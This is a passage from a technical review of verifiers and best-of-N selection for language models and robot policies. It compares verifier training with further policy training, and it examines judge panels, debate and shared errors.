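With σ = 10, a spread of 10 gives r = 0.71 and a spread of 2 gives r = 0.20. The gain is proportional to r times the spread, so cutting the spread to a fifth cuts the gain to about an eighteenth.

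The gain from selection grows with the variance among candidates for right-or-wrong answers, as it does for normally distributed scores. With two candidates, the formula from Dorner and colleagues gives a gain over a single draw of p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1), where p is the policy's success rate and p(1 − p) is the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome. A verifier with an AUC of 0.86 adds 18 percentage points when p is 50%, but only 3.4 when the policy nearly always succeeds (p = 95%) or nearly always fails (p = 5%).

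In the normal model, gain always rises with N, so overoptimisation never occurs. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a verifier with exploitable flaws and a correlation of about 0.50. At N = 4,096, that verifier achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's gain. Jiang and colleagues tested the relation between correlation and gain on models that generate video of how a physical scene will unfold. They found that correlation explained 63% of the variation in the share of the possible gain that verifiers achieved. For one model, going from 4 to 16 videos per scene raised the average quality score of the best video from 35.1 to 44.3, but raised the score of the video chosen by an internal-consistency check only from 27.5 to 27.8.

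### Correlation among candidates for the same prompt

Both r and d have to describe candidates for the same task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all the responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and using GPT-5's scores to select a response achieved 21% of the possible gain.

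The overall figure is higher because the judge detects that some prompts get better responses than others, which doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in quality, so the spread within prompts was √0.19, or 44%, of the overall spread. Using the overall r and d in the formula would overestimate the gain about fourfold.

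The judge's coarse scores added to the problem, because two responses to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg had the judge compare pairs directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21%, but the pairs included 500 easy ones that inflate the 61% figure.

### Where a robot's candidates diverge

The spread among candidates changes from step to step during a robot's run. While the arm crosses empty space or carries an object it has already grasped, there is usually one sensible way to continue, so the candidates are nearly the same. They diverge just before a grasp or a placement, when a small difference can decide whether the task succeeds. In 500 simulated runs, Park and colleagues found that high-divergence steps were few and came in short bursts.

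The usual way to train a verifier is to label every movement in a successful run as good and every movement in a failed run as bad. This is a problem because most of the examples then come from routine steps, where successful and failed runs look much alike. Park and colleagues' method, DIVER, gives more weight to the steps where candidates diverge.

At each step of a recorded run, DIVER draws K = 32 movements from the policy and takes the vector of internal activity from which the policy produces each one. The dispersion at step t is the variance of each coordinate across the 32 vectors, averaged over the D coordinates:

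u_t = (1/D) Σ_j Var(z_j)

DIVER then compares u_t with the other steps of the same run and converts it into a weight:

w_t = exp(β × (u_t − mean) / standard deviation)

With β = 0.5, a step one standard deviation above the run's average gets a weight of 1.65, and one equally far below gets 0.61. Limiting weights to between 0.4 and 2.5 keeps a few extreme steps from dominating. The verifier is a small network that learns to predict the run's success or failure from the internal activity behind each movement. Training multiplies each step's error by its weight and doesn't require anyone to label individual steps.

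Park and colleagues tested DIVER on 18 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, drawing 16 candidates at each decision. The policies were π0 and π0.5, two vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Selection | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single movement | 32.2% | 43.1% |
| Random pick from 16 | 33.0% | 44.1% |
| Verifier trained with equal weights | 34.9% | 50.6% |
| Verifier trained with DIVER's weights | 38.1% | 54.7% |

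A random pick is equivalent to a single draw, so the difference of about one point between the first two rows suggests how large the noise is. Weighting added 3.2 and 4.1 points over equal weights. Park and colleagues chose the training settings on RoboCasa with π0.5, which may inflate the results in that column, but they kept the same settings for π0 and for a real arm. On the arm, success over 96 trials rose from 58.3% for the policy alone to 65.6% with equal weights and 71.9% with DIVER. DIVER's gain over equal weights is six successes, which could be chance. The evidence for using a verifier here is stronger than the evidence for the weighting, though the weighting helped in every comparison.

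They also tested whether dispersion identifies the steps where the choice of candidate matters. At 500 simulated states, they tried each candidate in turn, let the unaided policy finish the task, and estimated the chance of success. The difference between the best candidate and the average is what a perfect selector would gain at that step, or d × M_N in the normal model. Its rank correlation with dispersion was 0.49, so dispersion is a useful but rough guide. For example, two routes around an obstacle can look very different and work equally well. Candidates can also be alike because they all fail. On RoboCasa's one navigation task, π0 never succeeded, with or without any of the five selection methods.

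DIVER uses dispersion only in training and still draws 16 candidates at every step of a live run. Skipping this sampling at routine steps would save computation, but using dispersion to identify those steps requires drawing several candidates.

Software agents seem to have decisive steps too. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that comparing alternative actions only in the closing phase of a run, about 4% of steps, solved 76.6% of tasks. Comparing them every five steps, which covered 21% of steps, solved slightly fewer, at 75.0%.

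### Problems that almost every attempt fails

Divergence among candidates is useful if some of them are right. On some problems nearly every attempt fails, which an average success rate doesn't show. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves MATH problems 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%, of them at least once. The figure is 61% when calculated from the success rates measured on each problem.

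Most of the shortfall comes from the 44 of 128 problems that the model almost never solves. As a rough check, suppose it never solves those 44 and solves each of the others 41% of the time, which keeps the average at 27%. Coverage at ten attempts would then be 65%, close to the real figure.

In this simplified case, each failure is also evidence that the problem is one of the 44 that the model can't solve. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 27% at the start, 22% after one failure, and 12% after three. After ten failures, the problem is almost certainly one of the 44, and an eleventh attempt has less than a 1% chance of success.

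### Mixing models with different failures

One response is to draw some of the candidates from another model. (Rewording the instruction is another source of variety, which some robot systems use.) This helps only if the second model solves problems that the first one fails. For a perfect verifier, Iyengar proves that moving some of N draws from model A to model B raises coverage exactly when

E[(1 − p_A)^N × log(1 − p_B)] < E[(1 − p_A)^N × log(1 − p_A)]

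where E is an average over problems. The factor (1 − p_A)^N is the chance that A fails all N times, so the comparison gives almost all its weight to the problems A can't solve.

Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and never solves any in the other half. Ten draws per problem from A give 50% coverage, meaning that at least one draw is correct on 50% of the problems. Model B solves 80% of attempts in the first half and none in the second, so replacing five of A's draws with B's leaves coverage at 50%. Model C solves none in the first half and 10% of attempts in the second. Replacing five of A's draws with C's raises coverage to 69%, although C's overall accuracy is only 5%, compared with 40% for B.

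Real models are more like B. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and both models solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Across pairs of models on MATH and on competitive programming, Iyengar estimated correlations from 0.67 to 0.96. Mixing the two models would add about 5 points if they failed independently, but the measured gain was 1.6 points. SPLIT, Iyengar's method for planning a budget from a small pilot, predicted a gain of 2.4 points.

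Newer and more varied systems also share failures. Of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were fixed by none of the 175 agent systems submitted to the benchmark, and 67 were fixed by fewer than 5% of the systems. Some of these tasks may be broken rather than hard, but extra attempts would be wasted on them either way.

### When a majority of judges lowers precision

Panels of verifiers have the same weakness. When a wrong answer looks right to most verifiers, a majority vote accepts it more consistently than a single verifier would.

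Let q be the chance that a judge picked at random accepts a particular candidate. A majority of three accepts it with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, which turns 75% into 84% and 25% into 16%. Larger panels push both figures further from one-half. Averaging over all correct candidates gives the panel's true acceptance rate, T_k for k judges, and averaging over all wrong ones gives its false acceptance rate, F_k. As with a single verifier, acceptance multiplies the odds of a correct answer by T_k/F_k, so a panel of k lowers the precision ceiling, compared with one judge, exactly when

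F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

A panel lowers the ceiling only if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of convincing any given judge, and the rest have a 5% chance. A very large panel raises the false acceptance rate from 47% to 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the true acceptance rate stays at 90%, and at p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if each judge accepts every correct answer with probability 60%, a large panel accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the extra false acceptances.

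Iyengar's data from eight language-model judges contain both outcomes. The table compares one call to a random judge with a majority of nine calls.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Problems on which the ceiling moved | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Average ceiling, one call to nine | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |
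| Change in verified accuracy, 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the extra judge calls did not help because most of the judges accepted so many of the wrong answers. On GPQA, the judges erred on different answers often enough that a majority vote removed some of the mistakes. A developer can find out which case applies by collecting several verdicts on each of a few hundred labelled answers.

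Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent votes:

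9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

If the average correlation between judges stayed at 0.391, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagreed about many of these items, so some are ambiguous, and part of that 9% may not be error in the ordinary sense.

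Requiring a candidate to pass several checks in a row has a similar limit. If 5% of wrong candidates pass a check every time, repeating it cannot bring the false acceptance rate below 5%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends a verifier from another model family or one that uses a different source of evidence, which is better suited to errors that all language models miss.

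### How debate removes disagreement

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested how debate affects a panel of seven models, each from a different provider. The models judged whether short Python programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate, where they saw one another's verdicts and reasons before voting again. An extended set of tests served as the ground truth.

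On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. Sending split votes to a human would have caught two-thirds of the errors before the debate but none after three rounds.

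The judges could have been persuading one another with good arguments, so Shu reran the first round with parts of the debate removed. These figures cover 280 programs that were usable in every version.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Nothing new, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
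| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts and reasons (full debate) | 93.9% |

Asking each judge to look again, without any debate, produced four-fifths of the increase. Showing judges the others' reasons as well as their verdicts contributed 4.3 points. In the real debate, 96% of the changes in verdict were towards the majority the judge had been shown.

Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. A single vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three. The replacement corrected the verdict on two of the 291 programs before the debate and on none afterwards. Losing that small benefit matters less than losing the warning signal.

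The 291 programs were easier than average because Shu had to drop any program for which a judge's reply was unreadable, and most of the dropped programs were contested. The pattern remained without the judge that gave most of the unreadable replies. It also appeared in a smaller MATH-500 test, where unanimous errors rose from one to seven among 141 answers. A developer who wants a debate can avoid the problem by recording the judges' first votes and using them to decide what to check.

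### Accepting on agreement and checking on disagreement

A common rule is therefore to accept an answer when the candidates agree and run a check only when they disagree. Agrawal and colleagues explain why this makes sense for a selector limited to the candidates. Such a selector can improve on the majority answer only if that answer is wrong and some candidate is right, and it can do worse only if the majority is right and some candidate differs, so it has no effect when the candidates are unanimous.

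*ReSolve* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule directly. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four solutions to each of 130 competition problems. The system accepted the answer on the 86 problems where the readable answers agreed. On the other 44, the same model read the existing solutions, checked the disputed steps and wrote a new solution rather than choosing one of the four. The agreed answers were right on 74 of the 86 problems. On the remaining 44, a majority vote was right on 17 and the checking procedure on 26. With a fresh set of solutions, the total number of correct answers rose from 92 to 99. The procedure did not turn a correct majority answer into a wrong one in either test. Most of the gain disappeared when the model saw only the answers and vote counts, without the written reasoning.

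Another version also checked the 86 agreed answers. This changed only one answer, replacing it with another wrong one, so all 12 errors remained. Skipping these checks saved about 54% of the tokens used for checking but only 6% of the total, because writing the four solutions used by far the most tokens.

Agreed answers were right 86% of the time, compared with 39% for the vote on disputed problems, so agreement was evidence of correctness here. But the policy also served as the checker, which may be why it missed every error the candidates shared. Of the agreed answers, 74 were right and 12 were wrong, so a rejected one would be more likely wrong than right only if the check rejected wrong answers at more than six times the rate it rejected right ones.

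Disagreement is a less reliable guide to where more samples will help. Jiang and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy was 15 points higher on questions where a small model's answers agreed. But drawing extra answers on the questions where they disagreed did no better than spreading the same number evenly across all questions. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, targeting disagreement raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.9% with the same amount of sampling, but all of the gain came from seven problems. A model's answers can disagree because it is close to the right answer or because it is guessing, and if it is guessing, more samples are of little use without a way to check them.

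The rule fails when the candidates confidently share an error, because their agreement means the system never checks the answer. When the candidates come from one policy, a consistent preference for a wrong answer is enough to cause this. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time has a 43% chance of giving it in eight out of eight independent samples. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that such fixed preferences accounted for essentially all the wrong consensus in the open-weight models it tested. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 55–59% of questions in three benchmarks, and 13–22% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

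Agreement between different models is better evidence than agreement among samples from one model, but different models can also share a mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which four models agreed but were marked wrong. Two were grading errors. The other four came from shared habits, such as giving an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared, confident errors between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but on too few questions to be sure.

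New information can expose some of these errors where a second opinion does not. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the model to argue against its own answer changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it retrieved documents that contradicted the answer changed 14–27% of the wrong answers and 3–6% of the right ones. For one medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, 6.2% of unanimous answers were wrong, and the documents changed 15.4% of those and 3.7% of the right ones, so only about one in five changed answers had been wrong. When an answer changes, it is therefore better to refer the question to a person than to submit the new answer.

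Most errors that the candidates share would still be accepted, so a developer who accepts answers when candidates agree needs to know how common these errors are. The developer can estimate this by checking a random sample of agreed answers against an independent source. If 100 such answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

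## Training a verifier or training the policy further: evidence from robots

Robot data is expensive to collect because a person usually has to operate the arm and every trial takes time. A developer with some recordings and a fixed amount of computation can use them to train the policy further or to train a verifier. The same recordings often work for either, so robot experiments can compare the two options fairly directly.

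### How choosing a movement differs from choosing an answer

Because a robot chooses again every few steps, small differences in the quality of each choice add up. In the simulated tasks that Hsieh and colleagues used, a run can include 65 choices. Suppose a task takes 20 choices and each has a 2% chance of ruining the task. The policy alone then succeeds 67% of the time. A verifier that cuts that risk to 1% raises success to 82%, while one that increases it to 3% lowers success to 54%.

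For the same reason, a selector that chooses at each decision can in principle succeed more often than coverage over complete attempts would allow. Hsieh and colleagues sampled two movements at each decision and had their verifier choose between them. On a real robot arm, success at putting a soft toy on a plate rose from 64% to 94%. A perfect verifier choosing between two complete attempts would have reached 1 − 0.36², or 87%. Each measured rate comes from 50 trials, so chance could explain the difference between 94% and 87%.

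A robot also can't take back a bad movement the way a language model can discard nine of ten answers. If an arm knocks a cup off the table, its next attempt starts from a different state. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, that one wrong action can end the task or damage the hardware, so the verifier often has to check an action before its result is known. They find that the verifiers that are easiest to obtain and available earliest, such as the policy's own confidence, are the least informative about whether the task will succeed.

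Robot movements are continuous, so there is rarely a single correct one. A common format describes each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for whether it opens or closes. Researchers often grade a movement by its distance from a human demonstrator's. This produces millions of labels with little effort, but it penalises different movements that would have worked just as well.

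A slow verifier can also leave the robot waiting. In simulation, Hsieh and colleagues measured 681 milliseconds per decision for the policy alone, 718 with their small verifier, and 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra as the verifier. At 15 commands a second, eight commands last about half a second, so a real arm would spend most of its time waiting for GPT-6 Astra, which did not achieve a higher success rate than the small verifier. Park and colleagues found a similar difference, with 1 millisecond for DIVER's verifier and 743 for a vision-language model.

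*Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) points out that a verifier judging each movement separately can also miss inconsistencies between movements, such as an arm starting around the left of an obstacle and then switching to the right. When Hsieh and colleagues gave their verifier a record of up to three earlier decisions, average success in simulation rose from 80.3% to 82.3%.

### RoboMonkey and the gain from an ideal verifier

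Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, began by measuring how much a perfect verifier could gain. They took 1,000 situations from Bridge V2, a collection of more than 40,000 recordings of a real arm, and generated 10,000 movements for each. The ideal verifier picked the movement closest to the demonstrator's. For OpenVLA, an open-weight policy with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the error by 59.3%. The error roughly followed a power law in the number of candidates k:

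error ≈ a × k^b

where a and b are fitted constants and b is negative. A fall of 59.3% over four tenfold increases in k averages about 20% for each.

These figures measure the quality of the best candidate, because the ideal verifier already knows the answer. Picking whichever of more than 100 random movements was closest to that answer also beat OpenVLA's first choice, which shows how much of the gain comes from the ideal verifier. With 64 candidates, Kwok and colleagues' trained verifier reduced the error by 21%. The value function V-GPS reduced it by only 6%, and its choices got worse beyond eight candidates, another case of overoptimisation.

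Sampling every candidate from a policy this large is slow, so RoboMonkey samples only a few and generates the rest by Gaussian perturbation. On the real arm, the procedure is:

1. The policy produces five movements.
2. The system fits a normal distribution to their positions and rotations, and a majority vote decides whether the gripper opens or closes.
3. It draws 16 new movements from that distribution, and the verifier picks the one it scores highest.

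This takes about 650 milliseconds, compared with about 1.1 seconds when the policy generates all 16. But unlike KDPE, this procedure can blend two routes around an obstacle into one that hits it.

To train the verifier, Kwok and colleagues sampled movements from a policy in recorded situations, grouped similar ones, and compared representatives of the groups in pairs. The movement closer to the demonstrator's won each comparison. They used the resulting 20 million comparisons, which required no human labelling, to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. As the number of comparisons grew, the system's success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 37.5% to 46.3%. Learning from comparisons also generalised better than learning to predict a movement's distance from the demonstrator's, with 6% lower error in unfamiliar settings with 64 candidates.

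In the main simulation test, RoboMonkey succeeded 47.5% of the time, about 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA alone. Kwok and colleagues tried several numbers of candidates and reported the best result for each task, which probably inflates the gain. On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, success rose from 35% (14 of 40 trials) to 60% (24 of 40).

They also fine-tuned both the policy and the verifier for LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated household tasks. The combination succeeded in 56.5% of runs, compared with 49.8% for the fine-tuned policy alone, so a verifier can still improve results after the policy has learned from the same kind of data. The extra computation might have helped as much or more if the policy had received it instead, but no version of the policy did.

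### RoVer and verifiers that suggest a better movement

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RoVer*, trained a much smaller verifier, with 200 million parameters, of which 40 million were trainable. Besides scoring a movement, it predicts the direction in which to change it. In training, Dai and colleagues add random noise to a demonstrator's movement and teach the verifier the direction back:

direction = (demonstrator's movement − noisy movement) / distance between them

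During a run, the system starts with the policy's proposals, adds candidates along the predicted directions, and executes the one with the highest score. The arm can therefore make a movement the policy did not propose, so the improvement from the verifier no longer depends entirely on the policy's samples. With the same number of candidates, this method beat random variation for two of the three policies tested.

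In CALVIN, a simulated test, a robot tries to complete up to five tasks in a row. RoVer raised the average number completed from 3.19 to 3.33 for one policy, from 3.61 to 3.84 for another, and from 4.01 to 4.12 for the strongest. Each improved figure is the best result across several numbers of candidates. The strongest policy plans several movements at once, but RoVer scored only the first, and adding candidates did not reliably help. On a real robot, success rose from 72.9% to 88.6% over 70 trials. All of the gain came on objects or positions absent from training and on one familiar task, stacking bowls. Here too, no comparison used the same resources to train the policy further.

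### CoVer-VLA and the wording of instructions

A later study by an overlapping group, *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes that comparison. It addresses robot policies' sensitivity to wording. For example, a policy told to put a Redbull can on a plate may pick up a red Coca-Cola can because "Redbull" contains "red". One remedy is to train the policy on many rephrasings of each instruction. The study's alternative, CoVer-VLA, uses rephrasings to train a verifier.

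The recordings contain only successful demonstrations, so the verifier has no examples of failure to learn from. Contrastive training gets around this by using other recordings as the wrong answers. Suppose a batch contains demonstrations of moving a carrot, closing a drawer and stacking blocks. Given the scene and instruction for the carrot, the verifier has to score the carrot movement above the other two. It converts each situation and each movement into a vector, and the score s_ij measures how well situation i matches movement j. For situation i, the training loss is

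loss_i = −log(exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij))

The fraction is the probability that the verifier gives to the right movement among all those in the batch. Training also applies the same loss in reverse, so that the verifier learns to match each movement to its situation. The final verifier had 1 billion parameters and trained on batches of 32,768, with 16 times as many instructions as the original data. Larger batches helped because they contain more wrong answers.

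This teaches the verifier which movement suits an instruction, not whether the movement will succeed. A grasp that closes a centimetre short may suit the instruction and still fail. In a test of telling demonstrators' movements from random ones, the verifier accepted 78% of the demonstrators' movements, and 76.5% of the movements it accepted were demonstrators'. If the test contained equal numbers of each, the verifier also accepted about 24% of the random movements, a ratio t/f of about 3.3. The policy's own near misses are probably harder to reject than random movements. However, the verifier can judge precision to some extent. Using it to choose among 16 of a policy's movements reduced the distance from the demonstrator's movement by 11%.

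### Choosing a phrasing and then a movement

Before the arm moves, GPT-4o looks at the scene and writes eight versions of the user's instruction, which takes about 11 seconds. One test instruction asked the robot to position "the energy can" on a "wide platter". GPT-4o's versions included placing the blue can on the yellow plate, which adds colours taken from the image. At each decision, the policy proposes five movements for each version, 40 in all. The verifier scores every movement against the user's original instruction. The system then averages the five scores for each phrasing k,

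S_k = (1/5) Σ_j s_kj

and chooses the phrasing with the highest average. Of that phrasing's five movements, the arm carries out the one with the highest score.

Suppose one phrasing produces scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another produces 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary best-of-40 would pick the movement that scored 0.9. CoVer-VLA picks a movement that scored 0.6, because the second phrasing averages 0.54 and the first only 0.34. Averaging gives some protection against a single bad movement that the verifier rates highly.

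The choice of phrasing matters because some rewrites are misleading. For an instruction to put a zucchini on a patterned cloth, several of GPT-4o's rewrites mentioned a plate instead. When the policy followed one randomly chosen rewrite throughout a run, it put an eggplant in a basket 78% of the time but put a Redbull can on a plate only 1% of the time. Its average success rate was almost the same as with the original wording, so rewriting alone does not explain CoVer-VLA's gains.

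### Comparing the four systems

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues tested the policy π0 on seven simulated tasks, four of them familiar and three with new objects and distractions.

| System | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| Policy trained on rephrasings | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| Original policy with verifier | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Policy trained on rephrasings, with verifier | 65.5% | 62.0% |

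The paper's abstract reports that verification beat policy training by 22 points on familiar tasks and 13 on unfamiliar ones. Those margins match the differences between the last row of the table, the combined system, and the second row, policy training alone, which are 21.5 and 13.3 points. They therefore measure what the verifier adds to a policy that has already had the extra training. Using a verifier instead of training the policy further is better by 13.0 and 12.3 points, the differences between the third row and the second. The main text gives 15 and 12 for this comparison. The 15 doesn't match the table and may be the verifier's gain over the original policy, which was 15.5 points.

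Even with the smaller margins, the verifier did better on average in both groups. It led by 16 to 27 points on four of the seven tasks, and the two approaches were within 4 points of each other on the other three.

When the two methods are combined, their gains partly overlap. On unfamiliar tasks, training on rephrasings added 19 points without the verifier but only 1 point with it. On familiar tasks, it added 2.5 points without the verifier and 8.5 with it. A developer who already has the verifier would therefore gain little from this kind of policy training on unfamiliar tasks, but might still find it worthwhile on familiar ones.

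Training the verifier also took less computation. It used 3.8 times as much as training the original policy, or about 4.8 times for the policy and verifier together, compared with 16 times for the policy trained on rephrasings. But this saving occurs only once, during training, whereas the verifier system has to generate 40 candidates at every decision.

### Limits of the CoVer-VLA result

Every test used adversarial instructions, which another model had worded to be difficult for the robot. One instruction was to arrange "the lush green element atop the yellowish-orange element", meaning to stack a green block on a yellow one. A system that rewrites instructions has an advantage on such tests, and the policy trained on rephrasings received no rewritten instructions at run time. The gain would probably be smaller for users who say "put the green block on the yellow block".

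The real-robot evidence covers only two tasks, both of which involve putting an object on a plate. Success rose by 30 and 60 points, but the original policy often failed to start moving, so it had 0% success in some settings. A large gain from zero shows that the system can correct a particular failure, but it is weak evidence about how the system would affect a policy that already works most of the time.

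A low starting point can also limit the gain. On PolaRiS, a harder simulated benchmark, the stronger policy π0.5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without the verifier and 13.1% with it. Most of the increase came from one task, cleaning a pan, where success rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. On the other two tasks, success rose from 0.0% to 0.7% and from 0.7% to 5.3%. With the verifier, the arm completed more of the steps in these two tasks but rarely finished them.

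Delay is a further problem. On one graphics card, π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to produce a single candidate, or 63 with the verifier's check. Producing and checking 16 candidates took 453 milliseconds, of which the check took only 8. Thirty-two candidates took 873 milliseconds. At that rate, the 40 candidates used in the experiments would take about 1.1 seconds. That may be acceptable for moving a carrot to a plate, but not for catching a falling object. A simulator can wait while the system decides, so the simulated success rates may not include the full effect of the delay.

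### A case where training the policy did more

Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, provide evidence in the other direction. They tested a small robot policy, SmolVLA, at two points in its training, with and without a verifier, on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks. The verifier scored eight candidates at each decision, and the arm carried out their average, weighted towards the highest scores.

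| Training steps | Policy alone | Policy with verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.1% | 76.4% | 22.3 points |
| 10,000 | 83.2% | 90.4% | 7.2 points |

Training the policy for another 5,000 steps raised its success by 29.1 points, more than adding the verifier to the shorter-trained policy did, and the longer-trained policy generated one candidate per decision instead of eight. The verifier also had the advantage of using image features from a version of the policy trained for 20,000 steps. A developer with that version would have little reason to use the 5,000-step policy.

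The gain shrank mainly because the policy had fewer failures left to correct. The verifier removed 49% of failures at 5,000 steps and 43% at 10,000. The share of pairs it ranked correctly also fell from 82% to 73%, perhaps because the better policy's candidates were harder to tell apart. Hiratsuka and colleagues caution that this may not be the main cause.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of extra training. SmolVLA at 5,000 steps was deliberately undertrained, so more of the same training helped a lot. In the CoVer-VLA study, π0 had already learned the tasks, and training on new wordings added little to its success on the familiar ones. It therefore makes sense to keep training a policy while it is improving quickly and to consider a verifier once the improvement slows. But a verifier isn't a reliable remedy for unfamiliar conditions. On a version of LIBERO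 with altered scenes, it raised the 10,000-step policy's success rate only from 20.9% to 25.6%.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would start from one policy and give the same data budget to training a verifier and to training the policy further. The same recordings may not suit both, since imitation needs good demonstrations and a verifier benefits from examples of mistakes. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) found that recordings of random actions improved a verifier more per scene than logs from a deployed selector, which mostly carries out movements it already scores highly. It may therefore be fairer to fix the budget for collecting data and let the data differ between the two methods.

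A policy's own runs can be used to train a verifier or to train the policy further. Hsieh and colleagues' verifier, trained on such runs, raised average success on three real tasks from 44.7% to 67.3%. They did not fine-tune the policy on the same runs, and that comparison could change the conclusion. In Hiratsuka and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning the 5,000-step policy on its own successes from ten runs per task raised its success from 54.1% to 63.7%, and imitating the movements that the verifier had helped to choose raised it to 70.6%.

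Training computation should be equal too, including any larger model that supplies features or writes instructions, and so should the time allowed for each decision. If CoVer-VLA can take 1.1 seconds, the alternative should be allowed a policy that takes about 19 times as long as π0.5 does to produce one candidate, such as a larger policy or one that reasons before it moves. Both sides should receive the same rewritten instructions, and the tests should include instructions in ordinary wording.

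Comparing verifier training with further policy training requires several levels of policy training and several numbers of candidates, because a single setting can favour either approach. In a preliminary test in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, a verifier raised success from 42% to 51% with 16 candidates but gave no gain with fewer. *Beyond Visual Quality* suggests also running each candidate from the same state to the end of the task, which separates the policy's failures from the verifier's.

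The cost of a verifier may also include retraining it when the developer changes policies. RoboMonkey's verifier was trained on OpenVLA's movements. In tests on recorded situations, it also reduced the errors of three other policies by 5% to 15%. But when Kwok, Zhang and colleagues paired it with π0, success on the familiar tasks fell from 41.5% to 7.5%. They attribute the drop to differences between the two policies' movements and to the verifier scoring one step at a time, while π0 plans several at once.

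## Dividing an inference budget between candidates and checks

A developer with a trained policy and a verifier must decide how to allocate the computation for each query. The system can draw more candidates, call a larger or second policy, or check each candidate more carefully. More candidates raise coverage, and better checks raise the chance of picking a correct candidate, so the best split depends on which of the two limits accuracy.

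### Early rules for splitting the budget

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose the inference method according to the difficulty of the question. They sampled 2,048 answers to each MATH question from a PaLM 2 model and sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model was right. They found the best method for each level on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. On easy questions the first attempt is often nearly right, so revising one answer repeatedly can work better than starting again. Hard questions may need several different approaches, which favours independent attempts or a search guided by a process reward model. Matching the method to the level gave better results than best-of-n while using about a quarter of the computation. On the hardest questions, extra inference of any kind helped very little, and using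 a larger model helped more.

The fourfold saving doesn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty. Snell and colleagues also tried an estimate that doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it averages a verifier's scores over the same 2,048 samples. Drawing 2,048 samples so that a single query can use 16 instead of 64 would make no sense. The method therefore needs a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute, and Snell and colleagues left that to future work.

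Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted the cost of checking. Their verifier is a language model that reasons in writing about a solution before giving a verdict, and it can check the same solution several times and average the results. With S solutions and V checks of each, the cost is

C = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2, so a solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 unchecked solutions.

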